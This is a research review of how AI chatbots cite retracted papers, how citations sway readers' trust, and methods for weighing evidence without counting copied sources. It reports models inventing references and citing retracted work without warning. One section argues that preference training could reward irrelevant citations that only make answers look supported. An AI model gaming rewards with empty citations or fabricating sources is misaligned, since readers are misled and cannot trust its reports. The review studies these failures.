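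All but a dozen of the retractions came before the model's training ended in October 2023. The researchers also took 61 claims from retracted papers, leaving out papers retracted only for duplication or ethics breaches, and asked the model ten times whether each was true. It answered yes, or something close to it, about two thirds of the time. It called a claim false in only 1 per cent of cases, according to The Scientist's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*.

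GPT-4o-mini was asked to rate the papers, not to say whether they had been retracted, so it might have omitted retractions it could have identified. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, therefore directly asked three openly released models without internet access whether papers had been retracted. He used the 161 papers from the earlier set that journals had retracted before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training ended.

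| Model | Retracted papers it recognised, out of 161 |
|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 29 (18%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25 (16%) |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 19 (12%) |

These were among the most widely discussed retractions, so the models probably do worse on obscure ones. All three recognised the same 14 papers, whereas independent guesses at these rates would have coincided on fewer than one, so the models weren't simply guessing. But when a model explained why a journal had retracted a paper, the details were usually wrong.

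For comparison, Thelwall gave the models the full text of 34,070 articles that no journal had retracted. The models wrongly described an article as retracted in 55 of about 49,000 usable answers, and 28 more times when given only titles and abstracts. His figures suggest that a model's claim that a paper has been retracted is worth a quick check, although he concludes that readers can safely ignore it. From titles and abstracts, the models identified 15 per cent of the retracted papers and wrongly flagged about 0.06 per cent of the others. If one paper in 1,000 has been retracted, a flag raises the chance of retraction from 0.1 per cent to about 21 per cent. The absence of a flag lowers it only to 0.085 per cent, which is almost no reassurance. A flag would probably be weaker evidence for papers less famous than these.

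A model also cannot tell from a paper's text alone that it has been retracted. When Thelwall asked Gemma 3 whether articles contained clear errors in their methods, it flagged such errors in at least 97 per cent of the articles from every journal he tried.

### When a model could look it up

Retractions are easy to look up. The non-profit Crossref, which registers scholarly articles, distributes the Retraction Watch database for free. Gracia found that OpenAlex, a free index of research, had correctly marked 392 of the 397 retracted papers in his sample. A program that checked each reference in OpenAlex before answering would catch nearly all the retracted ones.

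Chatbots don't reliably identify retracted papers, even when a user asks them to. Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 references and asked which ones were retracted. Fifty were retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, a German anaesthetist with a very large number of retractions, 50 were papers of his that had not been retracted, and 32 were by other people called J. Boldt. On average the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers, according to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*. They also wrongly flagged almost 18 per cent of Boldt's other papers and about 4.5 per cent of those by his namesakes.

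At those rates, at least roughly three in ten of the papers a chatbot flagged would have been sound. The gap between Boldt and his namesakes suggests that the chatbots were partly judging papers by their author's reputation. Reputation is a reasonable way to choose which papers to check first, but a poor substitute for checking them. The answers also changed when the researchers repeated the test three months later, and some chatbots now called papers "worth double-checking". A database lookup would have given much the same answer both times.

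Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, imitated a researcher getting to know a topic. Between June and September 2025, they asked nine free tools about the ten most cited retracted papers and five papers retracted shortly before the test. For each of the 15 papers, they requested an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, then asked whether and why the journal had retracted it.

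| Tool | All five answers correct, out of 15 papers | Included in a topic overview without warning, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

The last three tools, which are made for researchers, did worst. Labenbacher and colleagues think this may be because several of them search their own databases, which their makers don't regularly update with new retractions. With only 15 papers, small differences between tools mean little. The scoring was also strict, since a reply that called a paper "controversial" without mentioning its retraction counted as wrong. But a tool could do well on overviews by failing to find the paper.

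Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, counted separately how often models used a retracted paper and how often they warned about it. They turned the conclusions of 93 retracted stem-cell papers into questions, such as which study had found a certain effect. ChatGPT-4o based 74 answers on retracted papers and pointed out the retraction in about 47. Grok 3 based either 53 or 69 answers on retracted papers (the article gives both figures) and pointed out the retraction in 32. DeepSeek used only one retracted paper, but it invented references in 82 of its 93 answers. None of the three models called any of 20 sound papers retracted.

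Second-hand accounts of this research can be unreliable too. Labenbacher and colleagues report that ChatGPT used retracted papers without acknowledgement in more than 70 per cent of prompts in an earlier study of cancer imaging by Gu and colleagues. A news report copied in the AI Incident Database describes a test by Gu's team on 21 retracted medical imaging papers, in which the answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in three. These accounts are hard to reconcile if they describe the same test.

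*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a score that would reward AI research systems for checking:

R = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning ÷ all citations that support a claim)

If there are no supporting citations, the divisor is set to 1. An answer with 20 supporting citations, one of them an unmarked retracted paper, scores 0.95. Because retractions are rare, a system that never checks for them can still get a high average. Suppose it answers 100 questions, 95 on topics with no retracted papers and five where half of its citations are retracted. Its average score is 0.975, though it failed on all five questions where checking mattered. The score is most useful on disputed topics and those with a history of fraud.

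Even a perfect lookup can't flag a paper during the years before the journal acts, or an article that took its facts from a retracted paper without citing it. Labenbacher and colleagues point out that excluding every retracted paper would be a mistake for a general chatbot, because someone may be asking about the history of the affair. Clearly labeling the paper as retracted would serve that person better.

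### When the notice is in view

None of these results shows how often a chatbot finds a retraction notice and ignores it. Labenbacher and colleagues couldn't tell whether their tools had failed to retrieve the information or had mishandled it. To find out, researchers would need a record of the pages each tool opened.

The nearest evidence comes from corrigenda, the European Union's official corrections to the text of its laws. Gracia showed five models 59 pairs of passages, each with the original and the corrected wording, and asked which one applied. Without labels, the models chose the corrected version 53 per cent of the time, and the four larger ones mostly picked whichever passage came second. When each passage had a date and a label saying whether it was the original or the correction, the four larger models chose correctly 99 to 100 per cent of the time, and the smallest, Mistral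 7B, did so 65 per cent of the time.

Thelwall found something similar by accident. Three articles in his comparison set had "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles, and the models identified them as retracted in eight of nine answers based on the full text. The larger models therefore seem to miss retractions mainly because they aren't given the warning.

These were easy cases because the label was next to the text and the question was about nothing else. A model that writes a long summary from many pages has more chances to lose track of a warning, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did with its own note about fan fiction in the test described earlier.

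### Newer chatbots

ChatGPT 5 came out in August 2025 and is the newest chatbot named in these tests, so the error rates may be out of date. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) used 20 newer models to repeat the experiments behind 50 well-known findings about language models. By September 2026, 44 per cent of the effects had largely disappeared and another 34 per cent had weakened. Invented references, which made up 55 per cent of ChatGPT's citations in a 2023 study, had become rare. However, checking that a paper exists is enough to avoid an invented reference, but not to avoid citing a retracted paper.

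Two examples from October 2026 show that the failure still occurs. In *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, McIntosh and Agrawal (2026) asked ChatGPT for trustworthy research on how soy labels affect taste. It recommended a paper by the food researcher Brian Wansink as the most directly relevant study, without mentioning that the journal had retracted it in April 2017. They also asked for a trustworthy article on an immune system question, and ChatGPT recommended a 2015 paper as the "one authoritative citation", although the journal had retracted it in July 2024 for falsified data. McIntosh and Agrawal don't report how many other questions they tried, so we can't estimate from these examples how often this happens.

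### How people and models compare

Authors acknowledged a retraction in 5.4 per cent of passages, while ChatGPT-4o gave warnings in 47 of 74 answers (64 per cent), but this difference doesn't show that the chatbot is more careful. Each stem-cell question asked the model to describe a single paper, whereas an author may cite a retracted paper in passing along with fifty others. GPT-4o-mini gave no warnings in 6,510 replies, but that result isn't comparable with either figure because the model was rating papers, and 30 replies about the same paper are far from 30 independent tests.

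People and models both miss retractions because they rely on what they learned earlier. An author citing a paper can look it up again at any time, but a model needs search to find a retraction issued after its training.

Publicity seems to help people notice retractions more than it helps AI models. By the 2010s most authors who cited Wakefield's paper mentioned its retraction, but the three offline models missed more than 80 per cent of a set of highly publicised retractions. This comparison is also loose, because it compares one notorious paper with 161 others, some of which few people would recognise by title.

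The models look better than human reviewers at acting on a warning. In a trial presented at the Peer Review Congress, researchers emailed authors whose systematic reviews and guidelines had relied on retracted trials. Notifying more of the authors brought more replies but no more corrections. The larger models in Gracia's test nearly always followed the label. But the models only had to answer A or B, while a reviewer who removes a trial may have to redo the analysis and persuade a journal to publish a correction.

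Citations to retracted papers can also affect AI answers, because models learn from the articles that contain them. Hsiao and Schneider found that for every passage that acknowledged a retraction, about 17 cited a retracted paper without doing so. A model trained on those articles would learn from text that mostly presents the retracted findings as ordinary science.

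## How do readers respond to citations in AI answers?

Citations under an AI answer let readers check it and may lead them to a retraction notice the model missed. They can also make the answer look well supported to readers who never open them.

### Votes for answers with more citations

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied how people choose between chatbots that search the web. Visitors to a public website asked whatever they liked, saw answers from two unnamed models side by side, and could vote for the one they preferred. The site collected 12,652 votes on 13 models between March and May 2025.

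The researchers analysed the votes with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chatbot a strength score and converts the gap between two scores into a chance of winning. They added features of the answers, such as the number of citations:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(strength of A − strength of B + b × d))

Here d is the normalised difference between the two answers on a feature, and b is how strongly that feature is associated with winning. For the number of citations, b was 0.209, so if two chatbots are equally strong, a one-unit lead in d raises the chance of winning from 50 to 55 per cent. For answer length, b was 0.334, so the same lead raises it to 58 per cent.

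For about 800 conversations, a language model also compared the cited pages with the claims they accompanied. Voters favoured supporting citations (b = 0.29) and irrelevant ones (b = 0.27) about equally. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

These are correlations, and chatbots that retrieved more pages also cited more, so the extra material may have improved their answers. Many of the irrelevant citations were to pages on related subjects, which would have looked plausible to anyone who didn't open them. Answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse (b = −0.071), so voters did not simply favour famous sources. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad, or not current enough for questions about recent events.

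### Relevant, random and no citations

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that varied the citations in a chatbot's answers and left the answers alone. Each of 303 participants asked the chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Participants were randomly assigned to see zero, one or five citations, shown as bracketed numbers that revealed a web address on hover. Some participants got addresses relevant to the answer, while others got addresses from earlier participants' questions.

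Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could be due to chance. After adjustment for participants' age, education and other characteristics, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points, about a sixth of a standard deviation. Trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with relevant ones, and only 0.13 points higher than with no citations.

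Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increase trust, but their figures don't establish this. The gain was 0.13, with a margin of error of roughly 0.2 for groups of this size. That margin is probably too narrow, because the analysis treats ten ratings by one person as independent. The only direct comparison with uncited answers is limited to randomly cited answers whose citations participants had looked at. Trust in those answers averaged 7.55, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers without citations.

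Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment, with 4,927 American adults. Participants read Google's AI answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. Adding references to an answer, without changing its text, raised trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale, and willingness to share the answer by 0.12 points. Both effects are small but unlikely to be due to chance.

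Li and Aral also replaced a reference in some answers with a broken or irrelevant link. Trust fell by only 0.02 points, which could be chance. But they replaced just one link in each altered answer, so this is weak evidence about answers whose references are all bad.

Other experiments found that the effect depends on the setting. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) found that naming sources raised trust more than other kinds of explanation did, but only for factual or technical questions. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a gardening, physics or medical question. Source icons under the answer did not significantly raise trust. Participants also had trouble spotting errors, rating correct answers 3.78 on average and incorrect ones 3.63 on a five-point accuracy scale.

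### What happens when readers check

In a survey of 1,000 American chatbot users by Warren and colleagues, only 39 people said they never verify answers. But in experiments, people seldom look at the sources. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, participants held the mouse over a citation for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one. Hovering revealed only the source's web address, so the experiment can't show what happens when someone opens the page.

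Participants gave lower trust ratings to the answers whose citations they checked. They may have checked because they were already sceptical, or they may have become sceptical because of what they saw. Coming across a random address did not significantly lower their trust in the chatbot's later answers.

Making sources more visible attracts attention but few clicks. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025) reports an experiment in which 394 people used a chatbot to write a short essay on a disputed topic, with sources hidden or displayed in one of four ways. When the details were always visible, people moved the mouse over them about 25 times on average. In all four displays, people clicked on a source less than once on average. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), a study of 12 students and nine chatbots, found a click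 rate of about 12 per cent for ChatGPT, whose references the students used most.

Sources can still help readers catch mistakes. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions along with a chatbot's answer, which was sometimes wrong. The researchers varied whether the answer included an explanation and whether it included three links.

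| | Answer only | With sources | With explanation | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed when the chatbot was right | 67% | 73% | 78% | 80% |
| Agreed when the chatbot was wrong | 78% | 68% | 83% | 77% |
| Confidence when the chatbot was wrong (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.6 |

When the chatbot gave an answer without an explanation or sources, people agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Adding sources to these answers made people more likely to accept the right ones and less likely to accept the wrong ones. If the chatbot were wrong half the time, adding sources would raise the share of people's own answers that were correct from 45 to 53 per cent. But sources also made people more confident when the chatbot was wrong, and most people still accepted its wrong answers.

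Participants opened at least one source for 22 to 28 per cent of the answers that included sources. According to Warren and colleagues' summary of the experiment, checking sources made people better at judging when to rely on the chatbot, though some still relied on it too much.

The links in this experiment led to real and generally accurate pages, even when the answer was wrong, so a reader who opened them could find the contradiction. A false claim is harder to catch when the chatbot repeats it from a prominent page, because the page supports the answer. In the summer of 2025, a teacher who followed a link to Wang and Fan's paper would have found the same large benefit that the chatbot reported.

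Citations may work better when they show the evidence itself. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that opened the data analysis steps behind each claim. With these citations, people tended to rate correct claims as more accurate, and incorrect claims as less accurate, than they did with no explanation.

### Do chatbots that cite more get more right?

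In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), Suzgun, Shen and colleagues asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions in six languages about same-day BBC news. They ran the test over two weeks in February 2026 and told the chatbots to cite any sources they consulted.

| Chatbot | Answers with a citation | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.3% | 95.6% |
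| GPT-5 | 97.8% | 85.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 96.2% | 90.4% |
| Grok 4 | 88.1% | 95.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.2% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.31 (p = 0.54), so there is no clear relationship. With only six chatbots, though, the correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from roughly −0.7 to 0.9. Leaving out GPT-4o-mini lowers the correlation to 0.10.

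A comparison between chatbots also can't show whether one chatbot's answers are more accurate when they include citations. Accuracy and citation rates were both lower for questions in Hindi, where the chatbots got 79 per cent right and cited sources less often than in any other language. Suzgun and colleagues suspect that the searches found too little relevant material.

The chatbot's accuracy depended far more on finding the right page than on the number of links. About 71 per cent of its errors occurred because it found nothing relevant, or found a page on the same subject with different details.

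A good answer can also rest on poor sources. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) evaluated a government-funded service that answered questions about the European Union before a national referendum. Experts objected to at least one source in over a third of the web-search answers they reviewed, nearly always because the source was untrustworthy or irrelevant. They could not have predicted these source problems from the quality of the answers, which were often fluent and on topic.

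### Could training on preferences encourage empty citations?

Developers often train chatbots on votes like those in *Search Arena*. They first train a reward model, which predicts how much people will like an answer. They then adjust the chatbot to earn higher rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. Suppose an irrelevant citation raises an answer's reward by r, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In a standard version of this training, the best trade-off between reward and penalty is:

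new odds of adding the citation = old odds × e^(r/λ)

If r is 0.27 and λ is 0.1, the odds rise about fifteenfold. A chatbot that added such a citation to 10 per cent of its answers before training would add one to 62 per cent afterwards. A reward difference of 0.27 corresponds to winning only 57 per cent of votes, so training can turn a slight preference among voters into a large increase in these citations. If the reward for a supporting citation is 0.29, only 0.02 higher, training also gives the chatbot little incentive to find one.

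The numbers are only an illustration, because the 0.27 figure is for one unit of a normalised difference and may not be the effect of adding one citation. *Search Arena* is evidence that the incentive exists, but not direct evidence of what training does, because Miroyan and colleagues did not train a chatbot on the votes. The irrelevant citations they found could equally come from careless searching. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model, one on votes that favour extra citations and one on votes that don't, and count the unsupported citations in each copy's answers.

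Developers could reduce the incentive by using a program to check each citation and rewarding only those that support the claim. Miroyan and colleagues similarly suggest combining people's preferences with measures of factual accuracy and of whether citations match claims.

### From one model's citation to the next

Suppose a teacher asks a chatbot about classroom software, and the chatbot names a study. She cites the study in a report, and her colleagues copy the reference. The study now has more citations and links, so search engines that rank pages by links return it more often. It also appears more often in the text that developers use to train the next model, so that model is more likely to name it.

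Researchers have measured the start of this loop. There is evidence that models favour already famous papers, and *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that the pages chatbots cited came from higher-ranked websites than their search results did overall. The paper calls these websites more authoritative, but the ranking it used, Tranco, measures popularity.

*Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Allaham and Diakopoulos's audit of four AI search engines, measured how unevenly citations were spread across websites. The Gini index, which is 0 if every site receives the same number of citations and close to 1 if one site receives nearly all of them, was 0.68. This figure alone doesn't show how much of the unevenness came from the AI systems, since links and visits are also unevenly spread across websites.

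The reader experiments measure the next step, whether people look at the sources. They don't track what participants later cite. He and Liu's participants wrote essays, but the published analysis covers only their length and the time spent on them.

People can cite a source without opening it, so low click rates don't rule out the loop. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) describes a 2003 analysis by Simkin and Roychowdhury, who traced copied misprints and estimated that authors take 70 to 90 per cent of citations from other reference lists without reading the original.

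A loop can also run with little human involvement. About 16 per cent of the sources cited in Allaham and Diakopoulos's audit were AI-generated, according to *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026). *sciwrite-lint* argues that AI-assisted papers can pass on invented references by citing each other, without a human checking them, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

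The loop's effect depends on how strongly models favour the most-cited source. Suppose two equally good studies have 60 and 40 citations. If models name them in those proportions and people cite what the models name, the first study's expected share stays at 60 per cent. Suppose instead that half of all new citations come from people whose chatbot always names the first study, while the rest follow the existing proportions. The first study's share rises to 70 per cent after 100 new citations and to 77.5 per cent after another 200, although nobody has learned anything new about either study.

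### Making claims prominent on purpose

Companies have reason to want chatbots to mention their products, and marketers call the effort to achieve this generative engine optimisation. The term goes back at least to a 2024 conference paper by Aggarwal and colleagues, which *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) cites. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) proposes ways to measure how often AI search engines select a page and how much the page seems to influence the answer, though a page can score well on both measures and still be wrong.

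Propagandists have the same incentive, but they promote beliefs instead of products. Models that give extra weight to repeated claims would be especially easy for them to influence.

Promotion isn't always deceptive, and a company may be making accurate information easier to find. But promoting claims regardless of whether they are true still makes prominence a weaker sign of truth. Suppose that 40 per cent of true claims in a field and 10 per cent of false ones become well known without any promotion. Learning that a claim is well known then multiplies the odds that it is true by four. If promoters make a fifth of the remaining claims well known, regardless of their truth, 52 per cent of true claims and 28 per cent of false ones become well known, and the multiplier falls to about 1.9.

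## How can evidence be weighed without counting copies?

Promotion and copying both add mentions of a claim without adding evidence for it. In an example from *LaunderBench* (2026), a test of AI research agents, every page an agent finds says that a place called Veramoor was founded in 1204, but the chain of citations ends at one anonymous forum post whose writer admits to guessing. Several methods are designed to prevent errors in such cases, either by finding the copies or by estimating how reliable each source is.

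### Links as votes

PageRank, the method on which Google built its search engine, does neither. It treats a link to a page as a vote for that page. A page divides its own score equally among the pages it links to, so a vote from a high-scoring page is worth more:

score = (1 − d)/N + d × (sum, over all pages that link here, of their score ÷ their number of links)

N is the number of pages and d is usually 0.85. A program finds the scores by recalculating them repeatedly, as with the authority scores that Greenberg gave to papers. Each page's score is the share of time a reader would spend on it if she followed a random link 85 per cent of the time and otherwise jumped to a random page. Like those authority scores, PageRank ignores content, and it counts a link in full even if the link's author copied it from someone else's list.

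### Shared mistakes reveal copying

If two students give the same strange wrong answer in an exam, one probably copied, whereas a shared right answer may just mean that both studied. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) presents an algorithm based on this idea. It compares the values that sources give for many items, such as who wrote each book, and ignores links and wording.

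Let ε be the chance that an independent source gives a wrong value, n the number of possible wrong values (all equally likely), and c the chance that a copier copies a given item. The table uses ε = 0.2, n = 100 and c = 0.8.

| On one item, two sources give | Chance if independent | Chance if one copies the other | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| the same true value | (1 − ε)² = 0.64 | c(1 − ε) + (1 − c)(1 − ε)² = 0.768 | 1.2 |
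| the same wrong value | ε²/n = 0.0004 | cε + (1 − c)ε²/n = 0.16 | 400 |
| different values | 0.36 | (1 − c) × 0.36 = 0.072 | 0.2 |

These are likelihood ratios, so they multiply the odds that one source copies the other. Suppose the chance of copying starts at 20 per cent. Ten shared true values raise it to 61 per cent, while a single shared error raises it to 99 per cent. Each disagreement divides the odds by five, so three disagreements after that shared error would lower the chance to 44 per cent.

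To use these ratios, the algorithm needs to know which values are true, which is what it is trying to find out. It therefore alternates between the two problems:

1. It assumes that all sources are equally accurate and estimates the chance of copying for each pair.
2. It counts the votes for each value, giving less weight to likely copiers and more to accurate sources.
3. It re-estimates each source's accuracy as the average probability that its values are true.
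4. It repeats these steps with the new estimates until they settle.

A source's vote is multiplied by 1 − c × (chance of copying) for each related source already counted. Three sources that almost certainly copy from one another therefore count as about 1 + 0.21 + 0.04 = 1.25 votes. A source with accuracy A also gets a weight of ln(nA/(1 − A)), which comes from Bayes' rule.

Dong and colleagues illustrate this with five sources that list the employers of five researchers. Only the first source is right about all five. The fourth and fifth copied from the third, so a simple majority vote is wrong about three researchers. In the first round, the basic algorithm estimates a 99 per cent probability of copying for the copiers, but also 87 per cent for the first two sources, because they agree on three researchers. Once it has provisional answers, those three shared values all turn out to be true,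 and the estimate for the first two sources falls to 18 per cent. The estimate for the copiers stays high because they share errors.

This version gets four researchers right, and adding accuracy weights corrects the fifth. By the eleventh round, the algorithm estimates the accuracies at 97, 61, 40, 40 and 21 per cent without having been given the correct answers. The true figures are 100, 60, 40, 40 and 20 per cent.

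A larger test used 24,364 listings from 877 online bookshops, which often gave different authors for the same book. Dong and colleagues checked the results against the covers of 100 books.

| Method | Correct author lists |
|---|---|
| Simple vote | 71% |
| Vote weighted by accuracy | 79% |
| Vote with copy detection | 83% |
| Both | 87% |
| Both, with similar lists supporting each other | 89% |

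With only 100 books, the smaller differences could be chance. A vote among just the ten bookshops that others seemed to copy most was right for only 58 per cent of the books, which was worse than a vote among all the shops.

Copy detection works less well if people make the same mistake independently. The ratio of 400 assumes a hundred equally likely errors. If half of all errors are the same popular misconception, the ratio falls to about 16. A yes-or-no question, such as whether ChatGPT helps students, has only one wrong answer, so the ratio is about 4. If nearly everyone shares an error, the algorithm treats it as true, and sharing it then counts as almost no more evidence of copying than sharing a value that really is true.

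Careful liars can also beat the algorithm. In one simulation, liars tried to impose a single false value on a set of 25 sources. A thousand liars who copied everything from one another failed, but six who made up half of their other values themselves succeeded.

### Copies in different words

The bookshop analysis looked for copying only between shops with at least ten books in common. Two news reports may share only one claim, so a program has to look for signs of copying in the text instead. Copying between news reports can do real damage. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) mentions a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a false report that United Airlines had gone bankrupt a second time.

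Metales and colleagues, whose experiments on repeated news reports are described earlier, also measured how common copies are. In a sample of 200,000 English news articles, 18.9 per cent closely matched an article from another outlet. Their program, which compared overlapping five-word sequences, detected 92 per cent of reprints with small edits but none of the 600 articles that language models had paraphrased.

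They therefore added a second test, which treats the later article as a copy if fewer than 40 per cent of its names, dates, numbers and quotations are new. This caught 81 to 91 per cent of the rewrites, depending on the model that wrote them, and wrongly flagged only one of 100 independent reports. But it caught just 17 per cent of the articles that journalists had based on the same source as another article, because journalists usually add their own details.

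The researchers then inserted true and false claims into real articles. They showed a language model either every report of a claim or only the earliest from each group of copies, and asked whether the claim was true. The table gives the percentage of false claims that two small models accepted.

| How the false claim spread | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per group | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per group |
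|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reprints | 57 | 9 | 56 | 7 |
| Rewrites | 67 | 14 | 62 | 9 |
| Rewrites with invented details | 67 | 34 | 62 | 25 |
| Two outlets working together | 62 | 61 | 30 | 30 |

The figures for reprints are inflated because the same program had originally found those reprints. Removing copies did improve the results for rewrites, but it also removed repetition that had persuaded the models of true claims. Acceptance of true claims fell from 51 to 49 per cent in phi4 and from 34 to 24 per cent in Llama 3.2. Nothing helped when two outlets agreed on a lie and wrote separate stories, because neither had copied the other.

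Simply requiring two separate groups of reports is risky, because every copy the program misses looks like a new source. If the program has a 92 per cent chance of catching each of ten copies, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57 per cent. A liar can raise that chance by sending out more copies.

In medicine, even articles with entirely different wording and authors may not be separate evidence. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) counts evidence as independent only if it comes from a distinct study, trial or group of participants, so a follow-up report on the same patients is not independent. A program could only recognise this overlap by identifying the trial behind each article.

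### Scoring websites by their facts

A website's accuracy on questions with known answers is some guide to its accuracy on others. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, tested this idea at Google on 2.8 billion statements that programs had extracted from the web. Each statement had three parts, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA". Much like the bookshop algorithm, the method alternates between estimating which statements are true and estimating which sites are accurate. It can also start from Freebase, a public database of facts, so it doesn't have to rely on agreement alone.

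The main difficulty was that the extraction programs made many more mistakes than the websites did. In one example, four pages say that Obama is American, two say that he is Kenyan and two don't mention his nationality. Five extraction programs read these pages and together reported "USA" twelve times and "Kenya" twelve times. The method therefore estimates separately whether a page makes a statement and whether the statement is true. Otherwise, a program's misreading could lower a site's score.

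The researchers scored 5.6 million websites for accuracy, compared the scores with PageRank on 2,000 of them, and found the two almost unrelated. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15 per cent by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy. The researchers also checked by hand 100 sites with accuracy scores above 0.9 and judged 85 of them trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

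The method can therefore find accurate sites that few people link to. The researchers didn't check a sample of high-PageRank sites in the same way, so we don't know how much better the method is than PageRank at picking trustworthy sites.

Some sites earned high scores for trivial facts. A site about Hindi films, for example, could score well by repeatedly stating that the films are in Hindi. Accuracy on simple facts may be a poor guide to accuracy on harder claims, since a site can give every actor's date of birth correctly and still be wrong about vaccines. The method also could not detect copying among so many sites, so a false statement that many sites had copied could look well supported.

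### The surprisingly popular answer

People can make the same mistake without copying each other because they all know the same misleading fact. Many Americans think the capital of Pennsylvania is Philadelphia, rather than Harrisburg, because Philadelphia is the state's best-known city. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes asking each person for their answer and for the percentage of other people they think will give each answer. The rule is to choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

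Suppose that 90 per cent of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60 per cent say yes given that it isn't. People know these percentages but not which case is real, and at first they think the two cases equally likely. Each person then gets private evidence that points to yes or no.

By Bayes' rule, someone who votes yes thinks it 60 per cent likely that Philadelphia is the capital, and so predicts that 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 60 = 78 per cent will vote yes. Someone who votes no thinks it only 20 per cent likely and predicts 66 per cent. Since 60 per cent of people vote yes, the average prediction is 0.6 × 78 + 0.4 × 66, or about 73 per cent. More people vote no than predicted, so the rule correctly chooses no.

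People who know that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania also know that most others don't, and their predictions of how others will answer reveal this. Votes don't, even when people also report their confidence. Prelec and colleagues constructed two questions with the same votes and confidence levels but opposite correct answers, so no method that uses only those two measures could get both right.

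For the rule to work, people must answer honestly and have some idea of how the vote would split if either answer were true, and the crowd must be large. The evidence must also make an answer more common when it is true than when it is false. If people can't predict the vote and guess 50 per cent, the rule gives the same result as a majority vote.

The rule made 21 per cent fewer errors than a majority vote across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. It did best on state capitals, where it made 48 per cent fewer errors. On general knowledge it made only 14 per cent fewer, probably because most predictions there were close to an even split.

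The art questions show how a shared assumption can act like a copy. Most modern artworks sell for less than $30,000, so experts tend to guess low when they don't recognise a work. This is sensible for one expert, but a vote counts the assumption again for every expert who makes it. An average professional had a 30 per cent chance of recognising that a $100,000 work was worth more than $30,000, while a majority of the panel did so only 10 per cent of the time.

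The rule can't help if nobody in the crowd has the missing information. It could also favour a fringe belief if people underestimate how many others hold it. If 10 per cent of people think the Moon landings were faked and everyone predicts 5 per cent, "faked" is the surprisingly popular answer. The rule also needs predictions of how others will answer, which citations and web pages don't supply.

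### Voting among language models

Developers sometimes ask several language models the same question and take the most common answer. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) adapted the surprisingly popular rule to this setting. They calculated how well each model's answers predict the others' across many questions, instead of asking the models for predictions.

Used this way, the rule did worse than a majority vote. With four simulated models that were right 60 to 90 per cent of the time on two-way questions, the rule was right 80 per cent of the time and the majority 85 per cent. One reason is that accurate models tend to agree with each other, so their agreement is unsurprising. Suppose two models that are always right disagree with two that guess at random. The rule picks the guessers' answer because it was unpredictable.

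Ai and colleagues therefore reversed the rule, comparing each answer's votes with the number expected if the other models had answered differently. They also tried to estimate each model's accuracy from how often it agrees with the others. A model that is right with probability x on a question with K options then gets a weight of ln((K − 1)x/(1 − x)). This matches the weight in the bookshop algorithm, since K options include K − 1 wrong ones. On a four-option question, a model that is right 90 per cent of the time gets a weight of 3.3, and one that is right 70 per cent of the time gets 1.9. The better model can outvote one weaker model but not two.

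The table shows the percentage of correct answers from four models, including GPT-4o, that are now well behind the best.

| Task | Majority vote | Reversed rule | Learned weights | Best single model |
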